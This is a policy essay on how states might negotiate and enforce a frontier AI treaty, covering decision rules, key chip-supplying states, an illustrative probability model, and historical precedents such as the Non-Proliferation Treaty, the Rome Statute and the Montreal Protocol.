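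Market access is a more practical source of pressure. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the obligations to companies that place AI systems on its market, or make them available or use them there. An American company that sells a model in the EU is therefore subject to these rules even though the United States is not a party. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, because running two versions of a product is expensive.

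The EU can do this through the AI Act without a treaty, but a treaty would add other markets. If Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU all required the same independent evaluation before release, a developer would lose a large part of its foreign revenue by refusing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, which suggests that some companies could accept evaluation, although their promises let them decide when it is appropriate.

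Restricting market access works well for getting released models tested, but poorly for stopping a training run, because a company can train a dangerous model without selling it abroad and a government can develop one for its own use. Chinese developers that earn most of their money at home would also have less to lose from being shut out of foreign markets. The United States might treat the rules as a trade barrier and retaliate with tariffs, and a small group of allies could find it hard to stay united.

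Supporters also argue that a finished treaty would be ready when a more sympathetic government took office. Attitudes can change quickly. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under Biden, only four months before Trump returned to office. A later president could take it up without reopening the negotiations or asking for an invitation.

The landmine treaty shows the risk of relying on holdout states to join later. In 1998 President Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the armed forces could find alternatives to mines. President George W. Bush abandoned the goal in 2004, and no president since has asked the Senate to approve the treaty. Approval would require a two-thirds majority there, so electing a different president may not be enough. Governments that have joined a treaty can also leave it, as the withdrawals from the landmine ban showed.

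Waiting for other states to join is less of a problem for rules that would bring some benefit even without the United States and China. The willing states could agree now to evaluate models before release, share incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They could also write training limits into the treaty but delay them until the main AI powers had joined. That would spare their companies a one-sided restriction, though it would leave the most dangerous activity unregulated in the meantime.

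## What voting can achieve when only a few states matter

A vote can overrule key states on a treaty's text, but it cannot make them join and may make them less willing to. The choice of decision rule therefore depends on which states are key and how many there are.

### Who has the models, the computing power and the chips

The United States produced 50 of the notable AI models released in 2025 and China 30, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korea came third with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", since it includes models that researchers cite often. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American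 models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

The gap in computing power is wider. Since 2022, 72 per cent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese figure is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because little information is public. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

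*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent computing power remotely, so a data centre's location does not determine who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The American government could probably restrict some data centres abroad through the companies that own them, so the host countries matter less than their share of the chips suggests.

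Some states matter because of their place in the chip supply chain, even though they train few or no frontier models. Besides Taiwan's factories and the Dutch printing machines, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that four American chip designers used nearly all of the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025, and it expects the shortage to last through 2027. China depends on this supply chain too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

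Any list of key states will go out of date. Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A state with no such centre when talks open might therefore build a large one before anyone ratifies the treaty, if it can get the chips.

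### Each aim needs different states

The list also depends on what the agreement is for. The table gives a rough judgement for three possible aims.

| Aim | States it could not do without | Effect if other states stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | Strictly none, though the United States and China would have the most to report | Some warnings never arrive, but the rest are still useful |
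| Shared testing before release | The United States, or enough large markets to make American companies cooperate | Some models reach the public untested |
| A limit on training | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers; probably some countries that chips pass through | Development can continue in a country outside the agreement |

Incident reporting can start with almost any group of governments. If 30 governments warn each other about a model that has escaped its developer's control, they benefit even if China sends no warnings. Testing requires access to the models, so American cooperation matters most, but tests of American models would be useful even without tests of Chinese models.

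A limit on training is much more demanding, because one capable outsider can make the parties' restraint pointless. The number of capable outsiders depends on how strict the limit is. Under the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, about 1,600 H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in a week. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million such chips. A country with a ten-thousandth of that total could therefore break the limit, and many countries have that much. Far fewer governments could break a limit a thousand times higher, but it would also permit much more dangerous training.

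Transit countries matter too. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Few people would call Malaysia an AI power, but a chip register might depend more on its customs service than on the British or French governments.

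Finke imagines a training limit with a different membership, made up of the NATO countries and China, with some weaker AI developers outside. That group includes the Netherlands but not South Korea, Japan or Taiwan. It might hold for a while if the members pressed the others to join, as Finke expects, but it would begin without the main sources of chips and memory.

### A model of the four routes

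The probabilities in the following model are illustrative rather than estimated. An agreement succeeds if negotiators adopt a text and every key state joins. Suppose that two of the UN's 193 members are key states, each with a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to the text, and that each of the other 191, the ordinary states, has a 1 per cent chance of objecting. All states decide independently.

If all 193 states must reach consensus, the chance of success is 0.99<sup>191</sup> × 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or about 7 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the 191 ordinary states. Each is 99 per cent likely to accept the text, but there is still an 85 per cent chance that at least one objects.

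Now suppose the conference can vote, which makes adoption certain but annoys the key states, so that each has only a 50 per cent chance of joining. The chance of success, which requires both to join, is then 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 25 per cent. Voting is still better than consensus here, and would remain so unless each key state's chance of joining fell below about 27 per cent.

If the two key states negotiate alone, the probability that they agree is 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 49 per cent. Enough other states must then join their agreement. Starting with two states is more likely to succeed than a vote, which has a chance of roughly 25 per cent, only if the chance that enough others join is above about 51 per cent (0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25). A treaty among willing states resembles the voting case, provided enough of them take part, because its sponsors can adopt a text without the key states but still need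 them to join.

The results change if there are six key states, for example the United States, China, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Malaysia.

| Route | Two key states | Six key states |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all 193 | 7% | 1.8% |
| Vote | 25% | 1.6% |
| Key states agree among themselves | 49% | 12% |
| Chance of spreading that this small group needs to beat the vote | 51% | 13% |

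With six key states, the vote loses its advantage over consensus. It still removes the ordinary states' vetoes, but the drop from 70 to 50 per cent is now compounded across six states. The small group does better than the vote even if its agreement has only a modest chance of spreading. But the small group's chance of success has fallen to 12 per cent, so an aim that needs six states is unlikely to succeed by any route. This is a reason to keep incident reporting separate from a training limit, which could otherwise delay it.

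### Where the model misleads

States do not decide independently. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. Many of the others would probably follow a neighbour, an ally or a regional group. If the 191 ordinary states acted as ten blocs, each with a 1 per cent chance of objecting, consensus would succeed 44 per cent of the time and do much better than the vote.

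Key states also influence each other. The United States might accept a limit only if China did, and vice versa. If their decisions always matched, the chance that both agreed would be 70 per cent instead of 49. The supplier states might also follow once the two had a deal. If each of the other four key states then had a 90 per cent chance of joining, the six-state agreement would have a 32 per cent chance, nearly three times the figure in the table, even if the chance of a deal between the United States and China stayed at 49 per cent.

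Lone objectors often give way, particularly if the others change the text to meet their main concern. If nine out of ten ordinary states that dislike the text eventually let it pass, the chance of a final objection falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per state, and consensus succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. But some objectors hold out, as North Korea, Iran and Syria did over the Arms Trade Treaty, and the comparison with voting is very sensitive to how often they do. Consensus beats the vote if each ordinary state's chance of objecting is below about 0.35 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a small number with confidence.

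The model overstates the vote's chance of success in two ways. It assumes that a text will always get a two-thirds majority, although the AI governance draft of November 2026 would have fallen short. It also assumes that ordinary states will join a treaty adopted by vote, but counts a two-state agreement as a success only if it spreads. If the vote had an 80 per cent chance of reaching two-thirds, its overall chance of success would fall from 25 to 20 per cent, and the two-state agreement would need only a 41 per cent chance of spreading to match it.

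The most serious problem with the model is that each state's chance of joining depends on the treaty's terms. Negotiators could raise a key state's chance from 70 to 95 per cent by removing everything it disliked, and the result would count as a success in the model even if the treaty no longer limited anything. A vote might produce a treaty that is less likely to gain complete membership but would have much more effect if it did. Some terms can make joining easier without weakening the limits so directly. Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave if their view of the risks changes, and recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, though the parties would then have to accept the risk that one of them would use it.

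For these reasons, the choice of route should not rest on the percentages. The model is more useful for showing what to find out: how many states are needed to achieve the aim, how much a voting rule would deter those states, and whether ordinary states would object for long.

### What a vote still decides

A majority can still decide an agreement's text even when it cannot bind a key state. This matters most when the key states agree with the majority and another state objects. Suppose the United States, China and the chip suppliers all accept a register of advanced chips, but a government with no AI industry tries to block it over an unrelated sanctions dispute. A vote would save the register with almost no downside.

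Voting can also settle the agenda. Even in the Security Council, the five permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, which need nine votes out of 15. In December 2014 the Council put the situation in North Korea on its agenda by 11 votes to 2, over the objections of China and Russia, who could still block any action but not the discussion. A majority of states could similarly keep a training limit under negotiation while an AI power refused to discuss it, and have technical work ready if that power changed its mind.

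Finally, a vote shows who stopped a proposal. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to call on all states, especially those with major space capabilities, to help prevent an arms race in outer space. The draft followed reports that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, according to UN News' *Russia vetoes Security Council draft resolution on a weapon-free outer space* (2024). SpaceNews reported that the veto was expected, so the sponsors probably wanted the vote partly for the record. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, immediately used the veto to question Russia's motives, saying "Today's veto begs the question: Why?", according to Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024).

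Russia answered with its own draft, which called for a ban on all weapons in space. The draft failed on 20 May by 7 votes to 7 with one abstention, the same tally as a similar Russian proposal in April (Kuramitsu 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*). Each side could now accuse the other of blocking a ban. The repeated tally also illustrates how governments object in blocs.

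Blame influences a government only if the government cares about being blamed. The United States was nearly alone in voting against the UN's AI panel, and it did not change its position. An AI power might care more if a recorded vote embarrassed it in front of its own voters, or in front of allies whose chips and machines it needed.

### The Security Council and resolution 1540

The Security Council is the main exception to the rule that a vote cannot bind an unwilling state. Under the UN Charter, all UN members agree in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can act under Chapter VII and impose duties on every UN member. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

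The UN Security Council has occasionally used this power to make general rules. Its *Resolution 1540* (2004) prohibits every state from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from acquiring these weapons, secure related materials, and control their borders and exports. *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540* (Asada, 2007) compares such rules to a treaty that all UN members ratify instantly.

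The Security Council adopted the resolution seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003. Ahlström, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, explains that the sponsors wanted to avoid slow and politically difficult talks on amending the existing treaties. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, American officials took nearly three months to write a draft, another three to persuade the other four permanent members, and one more to win over the ten elected members.

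China used its position as a permanent member to have the word "interdiction" removed, because it distrusted an American-led programme for intercepting arms shipments at sea. Pakistan, an elected member with no veto, also won changes. It feared that the resolution would be used to press it to give up its nuclear weapons. The sponsors changed a passage on carrying out arms control treaties so that it covered only the states that had joined them, and made clear that the resolution applied only to the future. According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, they revised the draft three times, which let Pakistan vote for it. Changing the terms therefore won over a doubtful state, though Pakistan also knew that it could not block the resolution alone.

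A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large training runs, control exports of advanced chips and punish companies that train models in secret. It would bind Malaysia, South Korea and the Netherlands at once, without ratification by their parliaments. If the United States and China had already agreed on limits, the Council could extend parts of their agreement to all other states.

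The model gives a rough estimate of the gain from a Security Council vote. Suppose the United States and China agree with a probability of 49 per cent, and Russia, France and Britain each let the resolution pass with a probability of 90 per cent. If enough elected members also support it, the resolution passes about 36 per cent of the time. Relying on other states to join voluntarily is better only if they are more than 73 per cent likely to join once the United States and China agree.

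But the Security Council cannot impose limits on the two states that matter most, because each has a veto. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, made the same point about nuclear weapons in 2004. He said the Council could not enforce the obligations of the five members that had kept such weapons, because they also held the veto (United Nations, *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation*, 2004). Resolution 1540, adopted that year, did not limit the permanent members' arsenals. Several governments wanted it to address disarmament, and they obtained a mention in the preamble.

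Resolution 1540's wording would also need changing for AI. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If a resolution on AI copied that definition, an American or Chinese company with a government licence might fall outside it. The Council would then prohibit unlicensed training everywhere but leave regulation of the largest developers to their own governments.

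Vetoes would matter again after adoption. Resolution 1540 lets each state decide what laws are "appropriate" and "effective", and Germany's ambassador said at the time that punishing a state for non-compliance would take another Council decision. If China or the United States broke an AI limit, it could veto the sanctions. A supplier state without a veto would lack that protection, and might reasonably resent strict duties drafted by governments that had exempted themselves.

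Legal and political resistance to the Security Council prescribing national legislation has grown since 2004, when India and Pakistan questioned its right to do so. *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007) argues that the Council exceeded its enforcement powers. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade and that political changes have made it impossible to expand the practice. A joint American and Chinese proposal might revive it, since both countries would already have accepted the rules they were proposing. Russia could still veto the proposal, and the two countries would need a separate arrangement with Taiwan, which is not a UN member.

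## Whether states that were outvoted or absent join later

A frontier AI agreement would leave out important governments at first, whether it began with a UN vote, with the United States and China, or with a treaty among willing states. Supporters of all three routes expect many of these governments to join later, but the record of past treaties is mixed. Governments that voted against a treaty have seldom joined it. Those that abstained or stayed away have joined more often, but usually after the terms or their own interests changed, and some took more than twenty years.

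### What happened to the objectors

The table covers seven treaties that went ahead without some states' agreement. Votes are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Treaty | Decision rule | Vote | Main objectors and absentees | Parties today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Agreement among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | None | France and China stayed away | Neither |
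| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | US-Soviet draft, then a vote of endorsement in the General Assembly | 95–4–21 | Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia against; France and India abstained; Beijing had no UN seat | All except India |
| Law of the sea convention, 1982 | Consensus first, then a two-thirds vote | 130–4–17 | Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela against | None |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Consensus, which failed, then a vote in the Assembly | 158–3–5 | Bhutan, India and Libya against | Only Libya has ratified; the treaty is not in force |
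| Rome Statute, 1998 | General agreement first, then a two-thirds vote | 120–7–21 | China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar, the United States and Yemen against | None |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Consensus, which failed, then a vote in the Assembly | 154–3–23 | Iran, North Korea and Syria against; China, India and Russia abstained | Only China |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Two-thirds vote | 122–1–1 | The Netherlands against; all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away | None |

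At the request of the United States, the Rome conference did not record how each state voted. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) gives the totals and reports that China, Israel and the United States said they voted against. Scharf (1998), in *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court*, names the other four states that did.

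All four states that voted against the Non-Proliferation Treaty eventually joined, but none did so before 1990, and none was close to having nuclear weapons. States cast a total of 18 votes against in the other five cases in the table. Of these states, only Libya later reversed its position, ratifying the test ban in January 2004, a few weeks after it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

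Abstention is a more hopeful sign. The 17 states that abstained on the law of the sea convention included the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany, and all 17 or their successors are now parties. They joined only after a 1994 agreement rewrote the deep-sea mining rules they disliked. Negotiators wanted the new rules to bring in the United States too, but it still has not joined.

These seven cases cannot isolate the effect of the decision rule. Sponsors usually call a vote because consensus has failed, so a treaty adopted by vote starts with determined opponents who might have stayed out under any rule. India opposed the 1996 test ban under both consensus and voting, and Egypt has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it let the treaty pass by consensus. A fair test would compare the same treaty and the same states under two different rules, and no such comparison exists.

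The sample also leans towards success, because governments tend to negotiate treaties they think are feasible, and ideas that never reached a conference do not appear in any table. On a subject as contested as frontier AI, outvoted or absent states may therefore be less likely to join later than these cases suggest.

### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The United States objected mainly that the court could try citizens of a state that had not joined if the crime took place on a member's territory. It proposed requiring the non-member's consent. The conference passed Norway's motion to take no action on the proposal by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Two Indian amendments failed in the same way. China complained afterwards that the conference should have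 adopted the statute by consensus.

The majority thus kept a strong court but gave up its best chance of American membership. The statute entered into force in July 2002 and has 125 parties, nearly two-thirds of the world's states. None of the seven reported opponents is a party, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*). The United States, Israel and Yemen signed at the end of December 2000 but never ratified.

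Five states told the conference that they had abstained in the vote on the Rome Statute. Mexico ratified it in 2005. Trinidad and Tobago said it would not sign for the time being because the statute excluded the death penalty, but it ratified less than nine months later, the second state to do so after Senegal. Singapore, Sri Lanka and Turkey have not joined. Russia voted for the statute and signed it, but did not ratify it.

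The International Criminal Court can work without the United States, since it can investigate crimes committed on the territory of its 125 members. But it has no police and relies on them to make arrests. In 2025 Tajikistan, a member in good standing, received President Vladimir Putin despite the court's warrant for his arrest.

American policy towards the International Criminal Court has varied. In 2005 the United States allowed the Security Council to refer the conflict in Darfur to the court. But in July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the threat he said the court posed to American sovereignty. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how an American official telephoned Chad's government on 23 July and asked it to reconsider its membership. Chad gave notice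 of its withdrawal four days later.

Seven members are now leaving the International Criminal Court, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). The US diplomatic campaign does not explain all seven withdrawals, because Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave notice in June, before it began. Tajikistan gave notice later, but may also have been responding to the court's criticism over Putin's visit. Hungary also gave notice in 2025, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government.

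The United States has also made the court's ordinary business harder. According to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the members' assembly met in The Hague in November 2026 instead of New York, and for 8 days instead of 11, because of American visa restrictions and sanctions on court officials.

The State Department told the Associated Press that it would call on countries protected by the "U.S. security umbrella" to reject the court. Many of the 24 governments that signed the September call or the Paris Declaration rely on that protection. Governments planning a frontier AI treaty without the United States should expect similar pressure if the treaty affects American companies.

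### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), an assessment that favours the treaty, finds that since the pandemic states have joined it at about the same pace as they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention when those treaties were the same age.

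No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and neither has any of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Sweden voted for the text in 2017, decided against signing, and joined NATO in 2024. The Ban Monitor argues that each new party adds to the political pressure for disarmament, but it also reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing heavily in modernizing and expanding their arsenals. The pressure could still have an effect, since nine years is a short time in which to change a nuclear power's policy, but supporters of a training limit could hardly wait that long.

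The parties have made more progress on work they can do by themselves. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and testing but postponed a decision on a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Similarly, a frontier AI treaty without the main AI powers could help its members prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks even if it did nothing to limit the models behind them.

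### Two nuclear treaties that began among a few powers

After years of failed talks on a complete nuclear test ban, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on a partial one in ten days in July 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The three governments opened the treaty to all states, and about a hundred more signed within months.

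France and China, the two states whose signatures would have mattered most, refused to sign. France already had nuclear weapons and China was about to test its first. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. France stopped after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and by then it was ready to test underground. Neither country has joined the treaty.

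The partial test ban was still valuable, because its three founders had carried out nearly all earlier atmospheric tests. French and Chinese tests added to the fallout but did not cancel the benefit of the founders stopping theirs. A limit on training frontier models would be more fragile, since one capable outsider could undo it. The founders of the test ban also gave up fairly little, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

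The Non-Proliferation Treaty came much closer to universal membership. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank until they agreed on it the following January. Other governments won some changes, including a promise by all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, and the treaty entered into force in 1970. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

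France said in 1968 that it would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave as though it had. France and China both joined in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. They gave up little by joining, because the treaty recognizes states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and both had done so. India first tested in 1974, so it would have to dismantle its arsenal and join as a state without nuclear weapons.

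The hardest cases were Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after their governments had ended their rivalry and opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors. All three had changed their governments and their relations with their neighbours before they joined, so the negotiators had given them a treaty to join once they had changed, but the treaty probably did not cause the change by itself. India, Israel and Pakistan built arsenals and have not joined.

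Nuclear suppliers also pressed governments to join. South Korea ratified in 1975, when Canadian financing for a reactor was at stake. The same method failed with India. Many suppliers cut off nuclear trade after its 1974 test, so India built its own reactors. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rules without requiring it to join the treaty, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it. A large enough country can sometimes stay out until its suppliers care more about trade or good relations with it than about whether it joins.

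Both treaties suggest that a small group can persuade most of the world to join if its members are the main source of the problem. But states without their own programmes joined far more readily than states that had them. Supporters of an agreement that starts with the US and China would have to be more successful at bringing in the next few developers than the treaties' founders were at bringing in states with programmes.

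### Why staying outside can pay

The economist Scott Barrett explained in a 1994 article, and later in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), why states stay out of treaties that would benefit them all. If others reduce a shared danger, an outsider benefits without contributing, which is called free-riding. No world government can force the outsider to contribute, so a lasting treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

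Suppose 100 identical states share a pollution problem. Each state that cuts its pollution loses 5 but brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 3. If all 100 acted, each would have a net gain of 100 × 2 − 5 = 195.

Yet members would leave a treaty of 100, because each would save 5 by leaving and lose only the 2 that its own cut had brought it. They would keep leaving until three were left. Each of these gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one of the three stopped, the other two would lose money by continuing (2 × 2 − 5 = −1), so they would stop too and nobody would gain. The three therefore stay. An outsider already receives 6 without making a cut and would get only 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 by joining. The three-member treaty is stable, but it achieves almost none of the possible benefit.

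Barrett found that when cooperation would bring the largest gains over acting alone, a self-enforcing treaty tends either to have few members or to require little of them. Some treaties avoid this problem because states benefit domestically from complying, as they do from clearing landmines.

For frontier AI, the incentive to stay outside could be stronger than in the example. An outsider would be safer because of other states' restraint and might also overtake them commercially or militarily. But a government that feared its own companies' models would gain less from free-riding, so whether it joins depends as much on its view of the danger as on the treaty's terms.

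### How the Montreal Protocol changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. A country that stayed outside would still have benefited from a thicker ozone layer, and could have sold the chemicals to customers whose suppliers were cutting back. The negotiators made staying outside unattractive by restricting trade with non-parties.

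From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled from non-parties. From 1993, they could not export the chemicals to non-parties or import products from them, such as refrigerators, that contained the chemicals. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the limits.

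In the example of the 100 states, suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each side loses 0.1 for every trading relationship broken. When the treaty has few members, an outsider loses little by staying out, but if it joined it would have to stop trading with nearly everyone. Once 65 states belong, joining becomes slightly better for the next state, which would get 123.6 inside the treaty and 123.5 outside. Each new member then makes joining more attractive to the rest, until all 100 belong. No state would then gain by leaving, because its total would drop from 195 to 188.1.

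Trade restrictions can therefore hold a large treaty together but may do little for a small one. The founders first have to reach the tipping point, and the Montreal Protocol's parties used money to help do this. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra costs that developing countries faced in giving up the chemicals. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. China, which had asked for financial help, joined in 1991, and India joined in 1992. Every UN member is now a party.

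The trade restrictions and the fund arrived at nearly the same time, so their contributions to this success are hard to separate. South Korea joined in 1992 and had a clear commercial reason to do so, because it exported refrigerators and other products covered by the restrictions. For India and China, the fund probably mattered more than the restrictions.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were finding substitutes. The American government estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. A training limit would start without such willing leaders. A company that wanted a more capable model would also have no obvious substitute, although the draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI.

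### Chips as pressure to join

Controlling AI chips is a tempting equivalent to the ozone trade restrictions because so few countries can supply the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would control exports of chips and of the materials and machines needed to make them. It would also offer access to AI infrastructure, which would serve roughly the same purpose as the Montreal fund.

In the ozone case, the pressure to join grew with the number of members, but for chips it would depend mainly on which states are members. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could deny most of the world new advanced chips from the first day, even if no other state joined. This favours starting with a small agreement that includes these suppliers over a large treaty without them, which could not cut off supply.

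The effect on a holdout would depend on its position in the supply chain.

| Holdout | What suppliers could withhold | Why the pressure might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A state that imports its chips, such as India, Brazil or a Gulf state | New chips and the right to rent computing power abroad | It already owns chips, buys smuggled ones or wins an exemption |
| China | Advanced chips, foreign memory and chipmaking machines | It designs and makes its own chips, and American controls already deny it many foreign ones |
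| A supplier such as South Korea or the Netherlands | Parts, design software and access to customers | It can hold back its own memory or machines in return |
| The United States | Taiwanese manufacturing, Dutch machines and South Korean memory | The suppliers depend on American technology, customers and military protection |

Chip denial would work best against countries in the first row. A Gulf state that wants large data centres needs new American-designed chips every few years, and would lose a great deal if the suppliers sold only to members. Suppliers should probably require buyers to accept the rules rather than formally join, as in the Montreal Protocol. Taiwan could then qualify by accepting inspections, and so could a government whose parliament was slow to ratify.

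Export controls would affect future chips more than existing ones, and many countries already have enough chips to exceed the draft's strict limit. Suppliers would therefore also have to search for chips already in use. For this reason, the draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, though a state that had not joined would have no duty to comply.

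China is much harder to pressure. A complete cut-off would slow it down, because its chip industry is far behind and still needs foreign memory chips. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so it has less left to withhold. Those restrictions have also given China strong reasons to build its own supply, much as the nuclear trade ban did for India. Offering to lift them in return for membership might persuade China more than threatening to tighten them. China would then receive more chips, but inspectors could see how it used them. The American government would have to decide whether that was better than keeping its lead.

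Chip denial would be nearly impossible to organize against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory stop American frontier training within a few years by refusing to supply it, but they would be cutting off their largest customers and confronting a country that protects Taiwan and South Korea against powerful neighbours and the Netherlands through NATO. The Dutch company ASML also uses American components in its machines. A UN majority or a group of willing states that excluded the United States should not count on this form of pressure.

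A ban on chip exports would reduce sales for companies in member states, whereas the ozone restrictions protected such companies from losing business to outsiders. Each supplier would be tempted to keep selling while the others enforced the ban. Barrett's free-rider problem would then return among the suppliers, unless they checked each other's exports or shared the losses.

Delay would also weaken the pressure. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to ease. A threat that would persuade nearly every importer to join today might have much less effect once China can export its own advanced chips.

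Failure to control chips could also drive out existing members. In Finke's example of a typical reason to withdraw, an outsider that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. A member would then want to resume training before the outsider caught up. If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the member might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Other members would then have to decide whether to leave too.

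## How entry-into-force and amendment rules can bring a veto back

States that lose the vote on a treaty's text may still be able to stop the treaty. If it takes effect only once certain states have ratified it, each of those states has a veto that a conference vote cannot override. If amendments require every party's agreement, a single party can also block the others from tightening a limit years later. A state that cannot block either step can usually withdraw.

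### The 44 states of the nuclear test ban

India could not stop the General Assembly from adopting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has helped keep the treaty out of force ever since. It can do this because of Article XIV, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), under which the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. The negotiators chose the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared on official lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

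By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, but they included only 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, the United States |
| Neither signed nor ratified | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
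| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

India objected in 1996 to being on the list. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on including India because they did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test.

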